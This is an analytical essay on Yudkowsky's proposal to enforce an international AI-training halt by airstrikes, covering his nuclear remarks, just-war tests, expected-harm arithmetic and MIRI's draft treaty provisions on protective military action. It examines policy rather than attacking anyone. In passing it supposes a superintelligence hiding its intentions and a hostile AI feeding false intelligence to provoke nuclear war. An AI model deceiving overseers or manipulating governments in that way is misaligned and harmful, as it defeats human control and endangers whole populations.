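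The White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), records laughter at this point. Jean-Pierre laughed too, and remarked on Doocy's delivery. “It sounds crazy. But is it?” Doocy asked. Jean-Pierre said several times that the government had a comprehensive process, and ended by thanking him “for the drama”. The next reporter apologised for turning to “a little more serious topic”, the detention of the journalist Evan Gershkovich in Russia.

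Nobody in the exchange mentioned airstrikes, and *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks* (Asher, 2023), The Independent's report on it, didn't either. Someone who followed the story through the briefing would have heard the forecast without the enforcement clause. Vice did report the clause, but not as Yudkowsky had written it.

### The nuclear remark on the Bankless podcast

The idea that Yudkowsky wanted to use nuclear weapons had some basis in what he said earlier in 2023 on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast. In the *Full Transcript*, a host asks why countries couldn't just agree to restrict AI. Yudkowsky replies that this would be much harder than controlling nuclear weapons. He asks the hosts to imagine that laundry detergent produces gold in smaller amounts but would end the world if a billion pounds of it were in one place. If every scientist calculated the same fatal quantity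 and told the politicians, he says, humanity might manage to control detergent everywhere. With AI, he says, “The threshold can't be calculated.”

He then asked how a world that had survived could have reached the point where the United States and China had a treaty under which “they would both use nuclear weapons against Russia” if Russia built too large a GPU cluster. He thought this future was almost out of reach, and a host responded by asking whether all hope was lost. Still, the treaty he imagined involved using nuclear weapons first against a country for building a computer cluster, which is very close to what he denied having proposed in TIME.

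In 2026 he took the remark back. He said he hadn't remembered making it and had been speaking off the cuff, trying to picture a finished world without recommending a way to get there. He wrote, “I recant and apologize for that phrasing and example.” He still objected that opponents had invented a quotation in which he called for “nuking datacenters”, and pointed out that conventional weapons would be enough.

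The retraction fits the TIME article he wrote in March 2023, which is a better guide to his position than an improvised answer on a podcast. The quotation was invented, but critics who remembered the podcast could point to a real remark.

### “Violence” and the force behind the law

Many people accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence. Some argued that anyone who truly expected extinction would already be attacking AI companies, so people like him couldn't mean what they said. Others warned that his words would eventually get someone killed, and a few made both arguments.

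He had begun answering this charge before the article appeared. On 10 February he complained on Twitter of a campaign to falsely portray people working on AI safety as advocating violence. When readers objected, he explained that by violence he meant individuals initiating force. He wanted police officers to exist. He also favoured an international ban on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, and would in principle accept military force against laboratories that broke it. He would wholeheartedly support a treaty against large training runs.

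His fullest reply came the day after the TIME article. He argued that every law rests on force, because people who defy it go to jail, and the authorities may shoot those who try to escape. An effective treaty may likewise require sanctions that starve families, or a war. He cited George Orwell, who thought that euphemisms helped brutal governments win support by hiding the harm their policies did. He also cited the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein, who thought it undignified for unarmed citizens to feel morally superior to the soldiers and police who protect them. He concluded that anyone who proposes a treaty owes the public a frank account of the force behind it. Critics could fairly answer that the harm would be too great, but he thought that by shouting “violence” they were punishing him for his honesty.

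He added that threatening force without ever having to use it is morally not very different from using it. Bertrand Russell conceded something similar in 1959 about his ultimatum to the Soviet Union. This admission rules out the easiest defence of an enforcement clause, that the force would never be used.

Yudkowsky is right on the narrow point that his TIME article does not incite individuals to attack anyone. In it, he asks governments to act under a policy they have announced. Attacks by individuals would not serve his purpose. As he has since argued, if one company or executive disappeared, others would buy the chips and carry on, so only a rule that governments apply everywhere could work.

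Whether to call such enforcement "violence" is harder to settle. One reader, who admired his bluntness, replied that a person shot by the police is no less dead because the shooting was legal, and that people speak of a state monopoly on violence because state force is violence. This reader had declined to sign any of the open letters, believing that an unenforced halt would bind only the most ethical developers and being unwilling to bomb data centres or ask a government to do it.

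Yudkowsky answered that ordinary people distinguish lawful from unlawful force. Someone who says they oppose violence doesn't usually mean that nobody may punch a mugger who attacks them. He has since explained that the difference is predictability. Force by a well-run state comes from a few known sources with rules that people can learn, so they can avoid it by obeying. This is a reasonable account of criminal law inside a country.

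The comparison with police work fits Yudkowsky's own proposal less well. A country outside the agreement could predict the airstrike and avoid it by not building the cluster, but it would be obeying a rule that other states had made without its consent. The strike would also normally be unlawful without the Security Council's approval. Yudkowsky accepted that unlawful force is sometimes right, so he could still defend the strike on moral grounds, but not by comparing it to police work.

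### Countries that never signed

The most probing criticism came from people who shared much of Yudkowsky's concern. Many were effective altruists, members of a movement that studies how to do the most good, and they argued about the article on internet forums for weeks. Several defended it as a proposal for a treaty backed by force. One critic replied that this description was too mild, because Yudkowsky wanted to strike any country that built a large enough computing cluster, even if it hadn't signed, and a treaty cannot be enforced against a state that never accepted it.

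Another critic knew of no treaty that authorises force against a non-member, except for defensive alliances such as NATO, where the non-member must have attacked a member first. The critic added that even the fear of nuclear proliferation had never led governments to sign an agreement to bomb any country suspected of having a reactor.

A third critic imagined Uganda training an AI to find a cure for a disease that was killing its people. Foreign governments with which Uganda had no agreement would order it to stop and bomb it if it refused. The critic thought this would be wrong even with compensation. Someone else asked whether Yudkowsky's supporters would accept the bombing of an American data centre if China and Russia joined the halt and the United States did not. The question is a good test of whether people support a rule for every country or only expect it to be enforced against others.

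Defenders compared the proposal to the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans developing and stockpiling such weapons. They argued that if a country refused to sign it and openly built biological weapons, other states would retaliate, possibly with military force, and that this would hardly have shocked the people who campaigned for the convention. On this view, Yudkowsky had only stated openly what treating AI like a weapon of mass destruction involves. The defenders also doubted that bombing would happen, because diplomacy and economic sanctions would come first and smaller countries would probably give in once the major powers had agreed.

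That is a plausible prediction of how governments would behave, but the convention gives nobody a right to attack. It has no inspectorate, and a member that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council. A strike on a non-member's germ weapons would need the same legal basis as if the convention did not exist. Even a member that broke the convention escaped punishment. The Soviet Union, which helped to found it, went on to run an enormous secret weapons programme, and no country attacked its laboratories.

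The comparison also assumes that large training runs already carry the same stigma as germ warfare. Governments banned the use of biological weapons in war in 1925, and almost none now admits to wanting them. In 2023, some of the world's most valuable companies routinely conducted large training runs. A treaty signed by nearly every country might eventually create a similar taboo, but the first strike on a country that had not signed could come long before that.

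On 31 March Yudkowsky agreed with his critics that most international agreements bind only their signatories, and that it would be “extraordinary” for an alliance to announce that it intended to strike an outsider. He relied on the precedent of Israel's raid on Osirak rather than on the convention, and said that without the raid Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence that the raid set off a larger, secret weapons programme makes that doubtful. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the raid is a poor guide to a strike on Russia.

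He could not meet the objection by limiting the clause to signatories, because the plan depended on applying it to other countries too. He wrote that no plan would be viable if every country had to join voluntarily. A coalition had to be able to go ahead without Russia, so it had to be ready to destroy a Russian cluster even if Russia threatened nuclear retaliation.

Yudkowsky thought the coalition should announce its policy well in advance. If Britain, the United States and China came to believe that a Russian cluster might kill their entire populations, they would destroy it whatever Russia threatened. It would be far safer for Russia to know this beforehand than to gamble that they were bluffing. Yudkowsky pointed out that this would hold even if they were wrong about the danger. His argument gives governments that have decided to strike a good reason to say so, but it doesn't show that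 they should strike. A public warning can also leave the other side unable to back down, as George Kennan feared in the Soviet case.

One forum critic reversed the roles to argue that threats of this kind would fail. The critic imagined China becoming convinced that AI was about to destroy humanity and giving the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI or face airstrikes on Silicon Valley. The critic put the chance of American compliance below 1%. Giving in would invite further demands, and Washington would be more likely to speed up its AI research and hide its data centres. China would then have to back down or risk a nuclear war, and neither choice would make AI safer. A demand from most of the world would carry more weight than one from a single rival, but the critic thought that a nuclear-armed country determined to refuse would react in the same way.

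The same critic doubted that a world ready to adopt the clause would need it. Governments frightened enough to risk nuclear war could also spend trillions on safety research, cut off a holdout's supply of chips and impose sanctions. The point about chips has some force, because a holdout would struggle to build a large cluster without factories and machines that the coalition controlled. But North Korea built nuclear weapons under some of the heaviest sanctions ever imposed, and a defender of the clause can reply that with superintelligence one such failure would be fatal.

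The critic's last worry was that false evidence could trigger a strike. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist, and Yudkowsky's proposal also called for strikes based on intelligence reports. If a hostile AI already existed and wanted to start a nuclear war, the critic suggested, it would only have to persuade the coalition that Russia was hiding a cluster.

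## Whether a very high catastrophe estimate justifies a strike

Some people in the 2023 debate thought that everything turned on the catastrophe estimate. One commenter on the forum LessWrong wrote that at a risk of about 1% nearly everyone would find Yudkowsky's proposals deranged. Above 50%, the commenter thought, everyone would become a “Butlerian Jihadist”, after the crusade against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. But the argument from near-certain doom to an airstrike has five steps, and a high estimate supports only the first of them:

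1. If governments leave a forbidden data centre alone, catastrophe is very likely.
2. Destroying it would make catastrophe much less likely.
3. That improvement outweighs the harm the strike would do, including any added risk of nuclear war.
4. No less harmful measure would work as well.
5. A government with good reason to believe all this may attack, even if the other country never joined the halt.

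### Comparing the risks

A single comparison covers the first three steps. It measures every harm as a share of the harm of human extinction, and for simplicity it treats permanent disempowerment as equally bad. Let p<sub>0</sub> be the chance of catastrophe without the strike and p<sub>1</sub> the chance with it. Let w be the added chance of nuclear war, n the harm of that war as a share of extinction's, and c any other costs. Expected harm is p<sub>0</sub> if nobody strikes and p<sub>1</sub> + w × n + c if somebody does, so a strike reduces expected harm only if:

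p<sub>0</sub> − p<sub>1</sub> > w × n + c

Suppose a strike adds a 10% chance of nuclear war, the war would be half as bad as extinction, and there are no other costs. The right-hand side is then 0.10 × 0.5, or 0.05, so the strike must cut the chance of catastrophe by more than five percentage points. These figures are only illustrations, but they show how the result can change:

| Chance of catastrophe without a strike | Chance with a strike | Reduction | Cost of the strike | Does the sum favour it? |
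|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.05 | No |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | No, narrowly |

A government that puts the chance of doom at 95% should strike only if the strike would reduce that risk by enough to outweigh the harm it would do. The estimate still matters because it limits how much risk a strike can remove. Suppose a strike would do as much harm as adding 5 percentage points to the chance of doom. A government that put the chance at 4% could never justify it, even if the strike removed all the risk. A government that put the chance at 20% could justify it if the strike halved the risk, since that would be a reduction of 10 points. Near-certainty of doom is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to justify a strike.

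Yudkowsky makes a similar point in his 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which argues against attacks by individuals. He asks how sure you must be that your child has terminal cancer before you start killing puppies, and answers that it doesn't matter, because killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. He also writes that shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity, since everyone would still die, only slightly later. A government that bombed one data centre while dozens of others kept running would achieve just as little. The strike he has in mind protects a halt that is already working everywhere else.

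The amount by which a strike reduces the chance of catastrophe can be calculated by multiplying four probabilities. Suppose a forbidden site has a 30% chance of producing superintelligence, which would then cause a catastrophe with 95% probability. Suppose also that a strike has a 50% chance of ending the project for good, and that if it does, there is a 30% chance that everyone else keeps to the halt and nobody causes the same catastrophe later. The reduction is then about 0.043, just short of the 0.05 needed. If the government were certain that superintelligence is fatal, the reduction would rise only to 0.045. Doubling the chance that everyone else keeps to the halt would raise it to about 0.086. A government already convinced of the danger therefore gains much more from holding the coalition together than from becoming surer of doom.

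Yudkowsky puts the danger above 95% for a world in which companies race to build superintelligence. The chance of catastrophe could be far lower in a world with a working halt and one violator, since the violator might fail. He could reply that if a halt tolerates one violation, others will soon follow. That is plausible, but it is a claim about how governments behave, and expertise in AI doesn't make someone an expert on that.

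A strike could also make catastrophe more likely. If the target country moved its work underground, expelled inspectors and dropped safety precautions to save time, p<sub>1</sub> would be higher than p<sub>0</sub>. The left-hand side would then be negative, and the strike would fail the test even if it did no other harm. Inspectors lost access to Iran's nuclear sites after the June 2025 strikes, which makes this a serious possibility.

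### Counting future generations

The value of n depends on whether future people count. If only living people matter, a nuclear war that killed four billion of the roughly eight billion people alive would be half as bad as extinction, so n would be 0.5. But extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. Suppose a trillion people would otherwise live in the future, and civilisation would recover from the war. If those people count too, the war would take four billion lives, compared with slightly more than a trillion for extinction, and n would fall to about 0.004.

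All three cases in the table now favour a strike, because the harm counted against it has fallen from 0.05 to 0.0004. Even a strike that was certain to start a nuclear war would be justified on this calculation if it lowered the chance of extinction by half a percentage point. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning fanaticism, because it lets a small change in the probability of an enormous loss outweigh almost any harm to the living.

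Yudkowsky has come close to saying that a very high catastrophe estimate justifies a strike. In 2023 somebody asked him on Twitter how many deaths he would accept to prevent artificial general intelligence. He answered that there should be enough survivors to sustain a population, with a food supply, because then “there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday”. He later deleted the tweet, worried that people would take it as support for a nuclear first strike. One defender pointed out that a person can think extinction worse than a terrible war without being committed to starting the war. That is correct, but anyone who would accept so few survivors needs some other reason to refuse to start it.

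With such a low n, the argument also no longer requires near-certain doom. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and thought a strike could halve it would expect a reduction of 0.005, more than ten times the harm of the strike. The same reasoning could justify wars over risky virus research or any other technology with a small chance of ending humanity.

Some philosophers would resist this conclusion because they deny that people who never exist lose anything, which brings n back towards 0.5. Others count future people but note that a nuclear war might threaten them too. If it had a one-in-twenty chance of preventing civilisation from ever recovering, n could not fall below 0.05. In practice, once the harm of a strike is put at only 0.0004, the decision depends on whether the strike would raise or lower the chance of extinction by a twenty-fifth of a percentage point, and nobody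 can forecast the effects of a war that precisely. Concern for future generations therefore gives as much reason to fear that a strike would wreck international cooperation as to hope that it would work.

### Yudkowsky's North Korean example

In his 2026 essay, Yudkowsky imagines that North Korea, which he believes has around 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data centre. He wants diplomats to tell its government sincerely, "You are terrifying the United States and China," and to warn that other countries will destroy the data centre with conventional weapons unless North Korea shuts it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, because its leaders probably know how that would end for them. Even if they might, he thinks it would be insane to let them break an arrangement that protects all life on Earth.

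The North Korean example is much more favourable to him than a strike on Russia, which he discussed in 2023. Suppose North Korea had a one-in-five chance of retaliating with nuclear weapons, and that this would kill 80 million people, or 1% of humanity. Suppose also that other fighting did as much harm as a further eight million deaths. The expected harm is then 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.001, or 0.003, even if only living people count. The strike would pass if it cut the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.3 percentage points. With the same chance of nuclear war and n at 0.5, a strike on Russia would have to cut the chance of catastrophe by more than ten points.

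The other conditions are favourable too. China and the United States are on the same side, so the halt is holding where most of the danger lies. North Korea depends on stolen chips and could not easily replace them.

But this would not justify bombing every site that breaks the rules. The compute cap in MIRI's draft treaty is so low that a roomful of chips could exceed it. If North Korea had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching superintelligence with its stolen chips, destroying them could not reduce the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.001, and the strike would fail the test. The coalition would need good intelligence about the size of the site and what was running there.

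Experts on Korea have also been more pessimistic about the consequences of an attack. The American Conservative's *Americans Must Reject Preventive War Against North Korea* quotes the security analyst Mira Rapp-Hooper on the earlier American idea of a limited “bloody nose” strike. She thought a war on the peninsula would do staggering damage and that starting one would be “opting knowingly for cataclysm”. Her argument concerned weapons that the United States could still hope to deter North Korea from using, whereas Yudkowsky would say that nobody can deter a superintelligence. In his scenario, China also supports the ultimatum. These differences matter, but neither would reduce the danger to Seoul if North Korea's leaders mistook the destruction of one building for the start of an invasion.

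He stresses the importance of telling the other side clearly what will happen. He mentions a view that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he read Britain's polite diplomatic warnings as conciliatory. A reader of the essay objected that Hitler did have an adviser on Britain, his foreign minister Joachim von Ribbentrop, who persuaded him that the British were bluffing. If the reader is right, blunter language might not have helped. A threat also has to be believable, and North Korea's leaders have seen decades of American threats that did not lead to war.

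### Better options in a frightened world

*Nuclear brinksmanship is not a good AI x-risk strategy*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2023), grants that enforcing a halt by military force may make sense for Yudkowsky, given his near-certainty of doom. But titotal argues that a world willing to risk nuclear war over AI could rely on sanctions, chip controls and a huge research effort instead. In such a world, most people's catastrophe estimates would be lower than they are now, which would weaken the case for a strike.

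A strike should be compared with the best available alternative. If doing nothing leaves a 95% chance of catastrophe and a strike lowers it to 55%, the strike looks worthwhile. But if sanctions and research could lower the chance to 58% without any risk of war, the strike would lower it by only three more percentage points while adding a five-percentage-point risk of war.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a later game-theoretic study, gives titotal some support. It models rival superpowers choosing between racing and stopping. It finds that stopping can be in a country's own interest when the expected loss from uncontrolled superintelligence exceeds the benefit of geopolitical supremacy. Critics of a moratorium usually assume instead that each country gains by continuing whatever the others do. The study concludes that the room for a moratorium still looks limited, though there are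 signs of a shift.

If every major government shared Yudkowsky's estimate, few would need to be threatened into halting development. But a government that refuses to join a halt probably doesn't share it. Scher and colleagues therefore want force available as a last resort, to deter leaders who wrongly believe that superintelligence would benefit them. More safety research would not stop such leaders, because it might take decades to succeed and they could build superintelligence first.

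In the comments on titotal's post, Daniel Eth said he had understood Yudkowsky to mean that governments would begin by asking nicely, move on to diplomacy and sanctions, and threaten force only if everything else failed. RobertM argued that the milder steps work because the coalition can fall back on bombing. titotal replied by asking readers to compare two treaties that are identical except that one includes a policy of bombing data centres in nuclear-armed countries. They differ only when a nuclear power builds a forbidden cluster and every other measure has failed, in which case the treaty with the bombing policy calls for nuclear blackmail.

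The comparison isolates the clause well, but it leaves out how the clause might affect behaviour earlier. A country that knows the coalition will never attack can try to outlast sanctions, as North Korea did while it built its bomb. Export controls on chips, however, don't depend on a threat of bombing. They work as long as the few companies that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines obey their own governments.

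On balance, the objection rules out strikes in most cases but not all. The milder measures are most likely to fail against a country that can make its own chips, absorb sanctions and ignore foreign opinion. Such a country is likely to be a major nuclear power, and striking one would be most dangerous. North Korea with stolen chips is an unusual case because sanctions might fail but an attack might stay comparatively limited.

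Titotal allowed that the clause could plausibly work if an AI trained on a cluster like GPT-4's had already killed millions of people, because governments on both sides might then regard such clusters as worse than nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky argues that there may be no such warning, because a superintelligence could hide its intentions until it was ready to act. Both could be right, in which case governments would not agree on a strike until it was too late.

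### The just-war tests

So far the argument has only compared expected harms, but many people think morality also limits what a government may do to reduce them. Thomas Hurka's *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014) explains that just war theory, the main philosophical tradition on when states may fight, is deontological, meaning it holds that an act can be wrong even if it would have the best consequences. The theory also forbids wars that have no reasonable hope of success or that do more harm than their benefits can justify.

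The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War* lists the usual tests for going to war as just cause, legitimate authority, right intention, reasonable prospects of success, proportionality and last resort. It argues that only proportionality and last resort are strictly necessary. A war that fails the others may still be permissible if every alternative is worse. This helps supporters of a strike, who believe the alternative is extinction.

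Just cause is still an obstacle. The just war tradition accepts defence against aggression and intervention to stop atrocities on the scale of genocide. A company that trains a model is committing neither aggression nor atrocities, and its government may sincerely expect the model to cure diseases. The philosopher Luban (2016), in the Russian translation of a 2004 essay on preventive war, excludes threats whose gravity doesn't come from the target's intentional acts. He thinks a doctrine without this limit would justify too many wars. He accepts a narrower doctrine that allows preventive war against serious threats from rogue states. That doctrine might cover North Korea if its leaders meant to use the AI as a weapon, but it would not cover a democracy with a reckless AI industry.

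RobertM's reply to titotal suggests an answer. We would stop someone from forcing other people to play Russian roulette even if that person didn't want to kill anyone and had something innocent to gain. Recklessness can justify defensive force, and a government that keeps building after repeated warnings is taking the risk knowingly. This is persuasive if the risk is anywhere near one in six. But we know the odds in Russian roulette, whereas informed people disagree enormously about the risk from a training run. Luban's worry therefore remains, because many activities seem that dangerous to somebody.

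Taken literally, the requirement that war be a last resort would forbid nearly every war, because there is nearly always something else to try. *The Last of Last Resort* (Aloyo 2014) describes the most plausible version as requiring a government to first exhaust every peaceful option that has a reasonable chance of success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a government must choose a peaceful option that is less likely to work than war if it would avoid enough harm to make up for the lower chance of success.

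Near-certain doom makes this rule very permissive. If failure means extinction, even a small drop in the chance of success outweighs a great deal of harm, so sanctions that would probably work may not seem good enough. Frightened leaders are also likely to feel that time is running out. The encyclopedia accepts that a preventive war could in principle be a last resort, but warns that people almost always overestimate what force will achieve and overlook its side effects. It therefore argues that the law should stay strict, citing the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Supporters of a halt could reply that large training runs take weeks or months, which leaves time to require an inspection, impose sanctions and set a deadline before anyone attacks. Fixed steps would slow leaders' decisions without improving their judgement.

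Judging proportionality resembles the calculation above, except that most philosophers give more weight to harm a government causes than to harm it fails to prevent. In the most favourable case in the table, the strike causes harm of 0.05 and reduces the danger by 0.40. It would still be proportionate if the harm it causes counted almost eight times as heavily. This extra weight therefore rules out strikes with a modest benefit but not those that would greatly reduce a near-certain danger.

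Some people would object to any weighting. In a nuclear exchange over North Korea, many of the dead would be South Korean or Japanese civilians who had no part in the dispute, and on a strict view of rights, nobody may expose them to that risk for the sake of others. But these civilians would also die in an AI catastrophe, so the strike could lower their total risk. They might reasonably accept it if they believed the catastrophe estimate, but if they didn't, the attacking government would be risking their lives because of a theory they reject.

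The test of success helps the case of those who expect doom. A strike with a 10% chance of averting an otherwise certain catastrophe lowers the danger by ten percentage points, twice the reduction required in the table. According to the encyclopedia, fighting against long odds can be justified when it is the best option left. But even a 10% estimate needs some support from experience, and the closest precedents are the attacks on nuclear programmes in Iraq, Syria and Iran. These provide little evidence about destroying software, which the owners may already have copied.

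### Disagreement among informed people

A government that believes doom is near-certain has to explain why most experts don't. The median estimate of the chance of doom in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%, and superforecasters have given lower estimates. Many philosophers think that when equally well-informed people disagree with you, you should move some way towards their view.

Someone who started at 99% and gave equal weight to the researchers' 5% would end up at 52%, which is still terrifyingly high and would not help the sceptics' case. Disagreement about the benefit of a strike matters more. If one adviser expects a strike to cut the danger by 40 percentage points and nine equally good advisers expect one point, the average is 4.9 points, just below the five needed in the table. Some of the nine might expect a strike to increase the danger, which would lower the average further.

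Yudkowsky denies that everyone's opinion deserves the same weight. He argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that people who found and fund AI companies are selected for not seeing the difficulties, since anyone who saw them clearly would have chosen other work. This is probably partly right, but it applies less to academics with no stake in the companies, and not at all to professional forecasters, whom people consult because of their record on ordinary questions.

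Two readers argued over this in 2023. One compared reckless AI development to juggling vials of smallpox in a crowded square, where you don't need to know exactly when a vial will break to see the danger. The other replied that scientists have a well-tested theory of smallpox and nothing similar for superintelligence. The comparison gives a good reason to stop the juggler, because stopping him does little harm and a mistake could kill everyone, but it gives much less reason for a military strike. An uncertain government can support a halt, pay for inspections and restrict chip sales. If the danger turns out to be smaller than it feared, it can reverse most of these measures, but it cannot reverse an airstrike.

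### When the most alarmed state acts alone

If several governments can strike and each decides for itself, the most alarmed one determines whether a strike happens. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that if agents who all want what is best for everyone each act on their own judgement, somebody will act more often than is good for the group.

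Suppose a strike would be a mistake, and each of ten capable states has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is needed. The chance that all ten avoid this error is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%, so there is a 65% chance that at least one attacks, even if none is malicious or foolish. In practice their errors would not be fully independent, because allies share intelligence, but shared intelligence can also mislead all of them together. To reduce this risk, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which discourages anyone from acting alone when others in the same position would not.

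If every power must agree to a strike, one that is complacent or corrupt can block a strike that would have saved everyone, as Baruch feared when he opposed the Soviet veto in 1946. Complacency may also be the more common fault at present. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. That lowers the risk of preventive war but may also lead them to underestimate the danger from AI itself. Even so, if a state cannot persuade any other well-informed government, that is strong evidence that it may be mistaken.

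The same permission would apply to strikes on American companies, which train many of the world's most capable models. If being nearly certain of doom entitles one country to bomb another's data centres, China could claim that right against the United States today. It would need only to be as confident as Yudkowsky is, whether or not it was correct about the danger.

Yudkowsky can consistently answer that the rule should cover everyone. His TIME article exempted no government, and the United States would have nothing to fear from enforcement if it joined the halt. He also wants force to be “predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided”, which fits a rule that everyone knows in advance but not a world in which several governments each enforce their own catastrophe estimate.

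Rivals may also consider attacking because they fear domination. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses how the United States could reduce that motive by convincing other countries that it would not threaten their existence, even if AI gave it the power to do so. It suggests that a modest increase in their confidence might be enough to prevent war, and presents restraint as one of several options worth considering. Restraint could make an attack on American laboratories less likely, but it would not reassure a government that expects American AI to escape American control, because promises about American behavior do not address that risk. To reassure that government, the United States would have to stop building superintelligence or prove that it could build it safely.

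The most developed answer to the problems of authority, unilateral action and symmetry is to give the decision to an institution. *The Preventive Use of Force* (Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, 2004) proposes that a state considering preventive force first enter a contract with a diverse group of other states and present its evidence to the Security Council. After the attack, an impartial body would judge whether the state's claims had been accurate and the force proportionate. If not, the state would face sanctions. States that had wrongly opposed the action would also face sanctions. If the Council blocked the action, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar rules.

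This would discourage both false alarms and convenient complacency. But it would be hard to judge an attack on a data centre afterwards. Inspectors might establish how many chips were there and whether the training run exceeded the compute cap, but not whether the unfinished model would have killed everyone, which was the claim meant to justify the attack. Banta (2020) counts this kind of scheme among the most sophisticated proposals for preventive war, but still criticises it.

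An institution like this might authorise a strike on North Korea if China and the United States agreed. It could hardly authorise one against either of them, since each has a veto in the Security Council. The alternative, a coalition of democracies, would exclude China, so Chinese leaders would see its ultimatum as much like an American one.

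## 2025 and 2026: treaty drafts that authorise force

Yudkowsky proposed airstrikes on data centres in one sentence of his TIME article. By September 2025, when he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's technical governance team had turned the idea into a nine-paragraph article in a full draft treaty, which is on the book's website. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that members of both houses of Congress, among others, had asked them for concrete proposals. The drafters say in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* that they are not policymakers, don't know international law well and want experts to review the text.

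Yudkowsky and Soares hope that few governments would have to be forced to comply. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, another page on the book's website, they argue that any government that understood superintelligence would join a ban for its own survival. If a government continued development despite international pressure, they think signatories might have to use military force, and that even a war would be justified if the violator chose to escalate. They want signatories to make this clear in advance so that nobody miscalculates. They cite the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent, but it is less encouraging than they suggest because inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium afterwards.

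### What Article XII permits

Article XII of the draft covers protective actions, meaning sabotage, seizure or military action against forbidden AI work. The signatories first agree that superintelligence developed anywhere would threaten them all, that Article 51 of the UN Charter lets states defend themselves, and that the speed and scale of the danger may require "pre-emptive" action. Most such action would be preventive rather than pre-emptive. The usual legal test requires an imminent armed attack, but the draft applies its test of imminence to the AI work, so a state may act on "credible evidence" that somebody is doing forbidden work or "imminently intends" to.

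The forbidden work must also be aimed at developing or deploying superintelligence. A developer could deny having that aim, but Article II of the draft requires signatories to assume it whenever someone breaks the training limits without authorisation. A government therefore needn't show that a training run could produce superintelligence, only that it exceeded 10<sup>24</sup> operations without permission. The response must still be necessary and proportionate, which should rule out air strikes on a single room of chips. The assumption doesn't cover someone who only hides chips, so an accuser would need other evidence of what the chips were for.

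Critics complained in 2023 that Yudkowsky wanted to bomb countries that had never signed any agreement. The draft still allows signatories to act against any state or other actor, “whether a Party or a non‑Party”.

The drafters want signatories to use force only as a last resort, after trying approaches such as trade restrictions, sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. But the draft sets no minimum time for any of these, and it waives them in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". That exception could cover many cases. Scher and colleagues calculate that 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach the compute cap in 1.2 days, and 100,000 of them in under three hours. The draft's dispute procedure gives an accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it, so a company could break the cap before its government had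 to reply. The dangerous runs would probably be much bigger, though. A run a thousand times the size of the cap would take 100,000 chips almost four months, which leaves time for sanctions and talks.

Permitted measures include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chip clusters, and military action to disable or destroy AI hardware and facilities. The listed targets are all equipment or buildings rather than people, but the list only gives examples. Signatories must minimise harm to civilians and essential services “wherever practical, subject to mission requirements”, which puts the mission first. The laws of war would still forbid an attack whose expected harm to civilians was excessive compared with its military advantage. But if a government believes that advantage is the survival of humanity, almost any number of civilian deaths could pass the test.

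Other paragraphs are meant to limit a strike. Signatories may not use protective action to take territory, change a government, seize resources or pursue wider military goals. As soon as security permits, they must publish the action's purpose, the activities and assets they are targeting, and the conditions on which they will stop, but they don't have to publish their evidence. They must stop once the treaty's agency certifies that the forbidden work has ended, once someone has verified that the chips were surrendered or destroyed, or once the attacker itself decides that the threat has passed.

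The most unusual paragraph forbids reprisals. Signatories promise not to treat a "measured" protective action by another signatory as a provocation, and not to answer it with force or sanctions. This applies even to the signatory under attack. If another signatory's aircraft destroyed a data centre on its soil, its government would have to accept that this was not aggression. After any such action, the treaty's executive council reviews whether it was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted.

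### The fuller agreement of November 2025

Two months later the MIRI team published the longer agreement by Scher and colleagues, with a commentary on each article. It keeps the cap of 10<sup>24</sup> operations and the monitoring of runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. The book's draft let a run between those figures go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days, but the November agreement requires American and Chinese inspectors both to be at the site and to approve the run in writing. Further training of existing models has a lower cap of 10<sup>23</sup>. By mid-2025 companies had trained between 50 and 100 models above the main cap, and nobody can recall the ones people have downloaded.

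Both drafts require governments to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) to a declared site within 120 days. In an appendix, however, Scher and colleagues expect monitors to reach the largest clusters on the first day but to need two years for those of 16 to 100 chips. Many governments could therefore miss the 120-day deadline without hiding anything.

Gathering the chips makes them easier to inspect and, if necessary, to attack. Scher and colleagues note that it would make the chips easier to disable if a member persisted in breaking the agreement, and that this prospect should discourage cheating. They chose not to require sites far from cities because they thought states could probably shut down a data centre without much harm to bystanders. They accept that other drafters might prefer to treat the data centres as military facilities.

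Signatories have fairly light duties regarding countries that stay out. They must deny those countries AI chips and chipmaking machines, and must assist, or at least not impede, other members' reasonable efforts to stop forbidden work there. They need not spy on or attack non-signatories. Leaving the agreement is much harder than staying out, because a member that withdraws must give 12 months' notice, surrender or disable all its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, and remain subject to protective actions afterwards.

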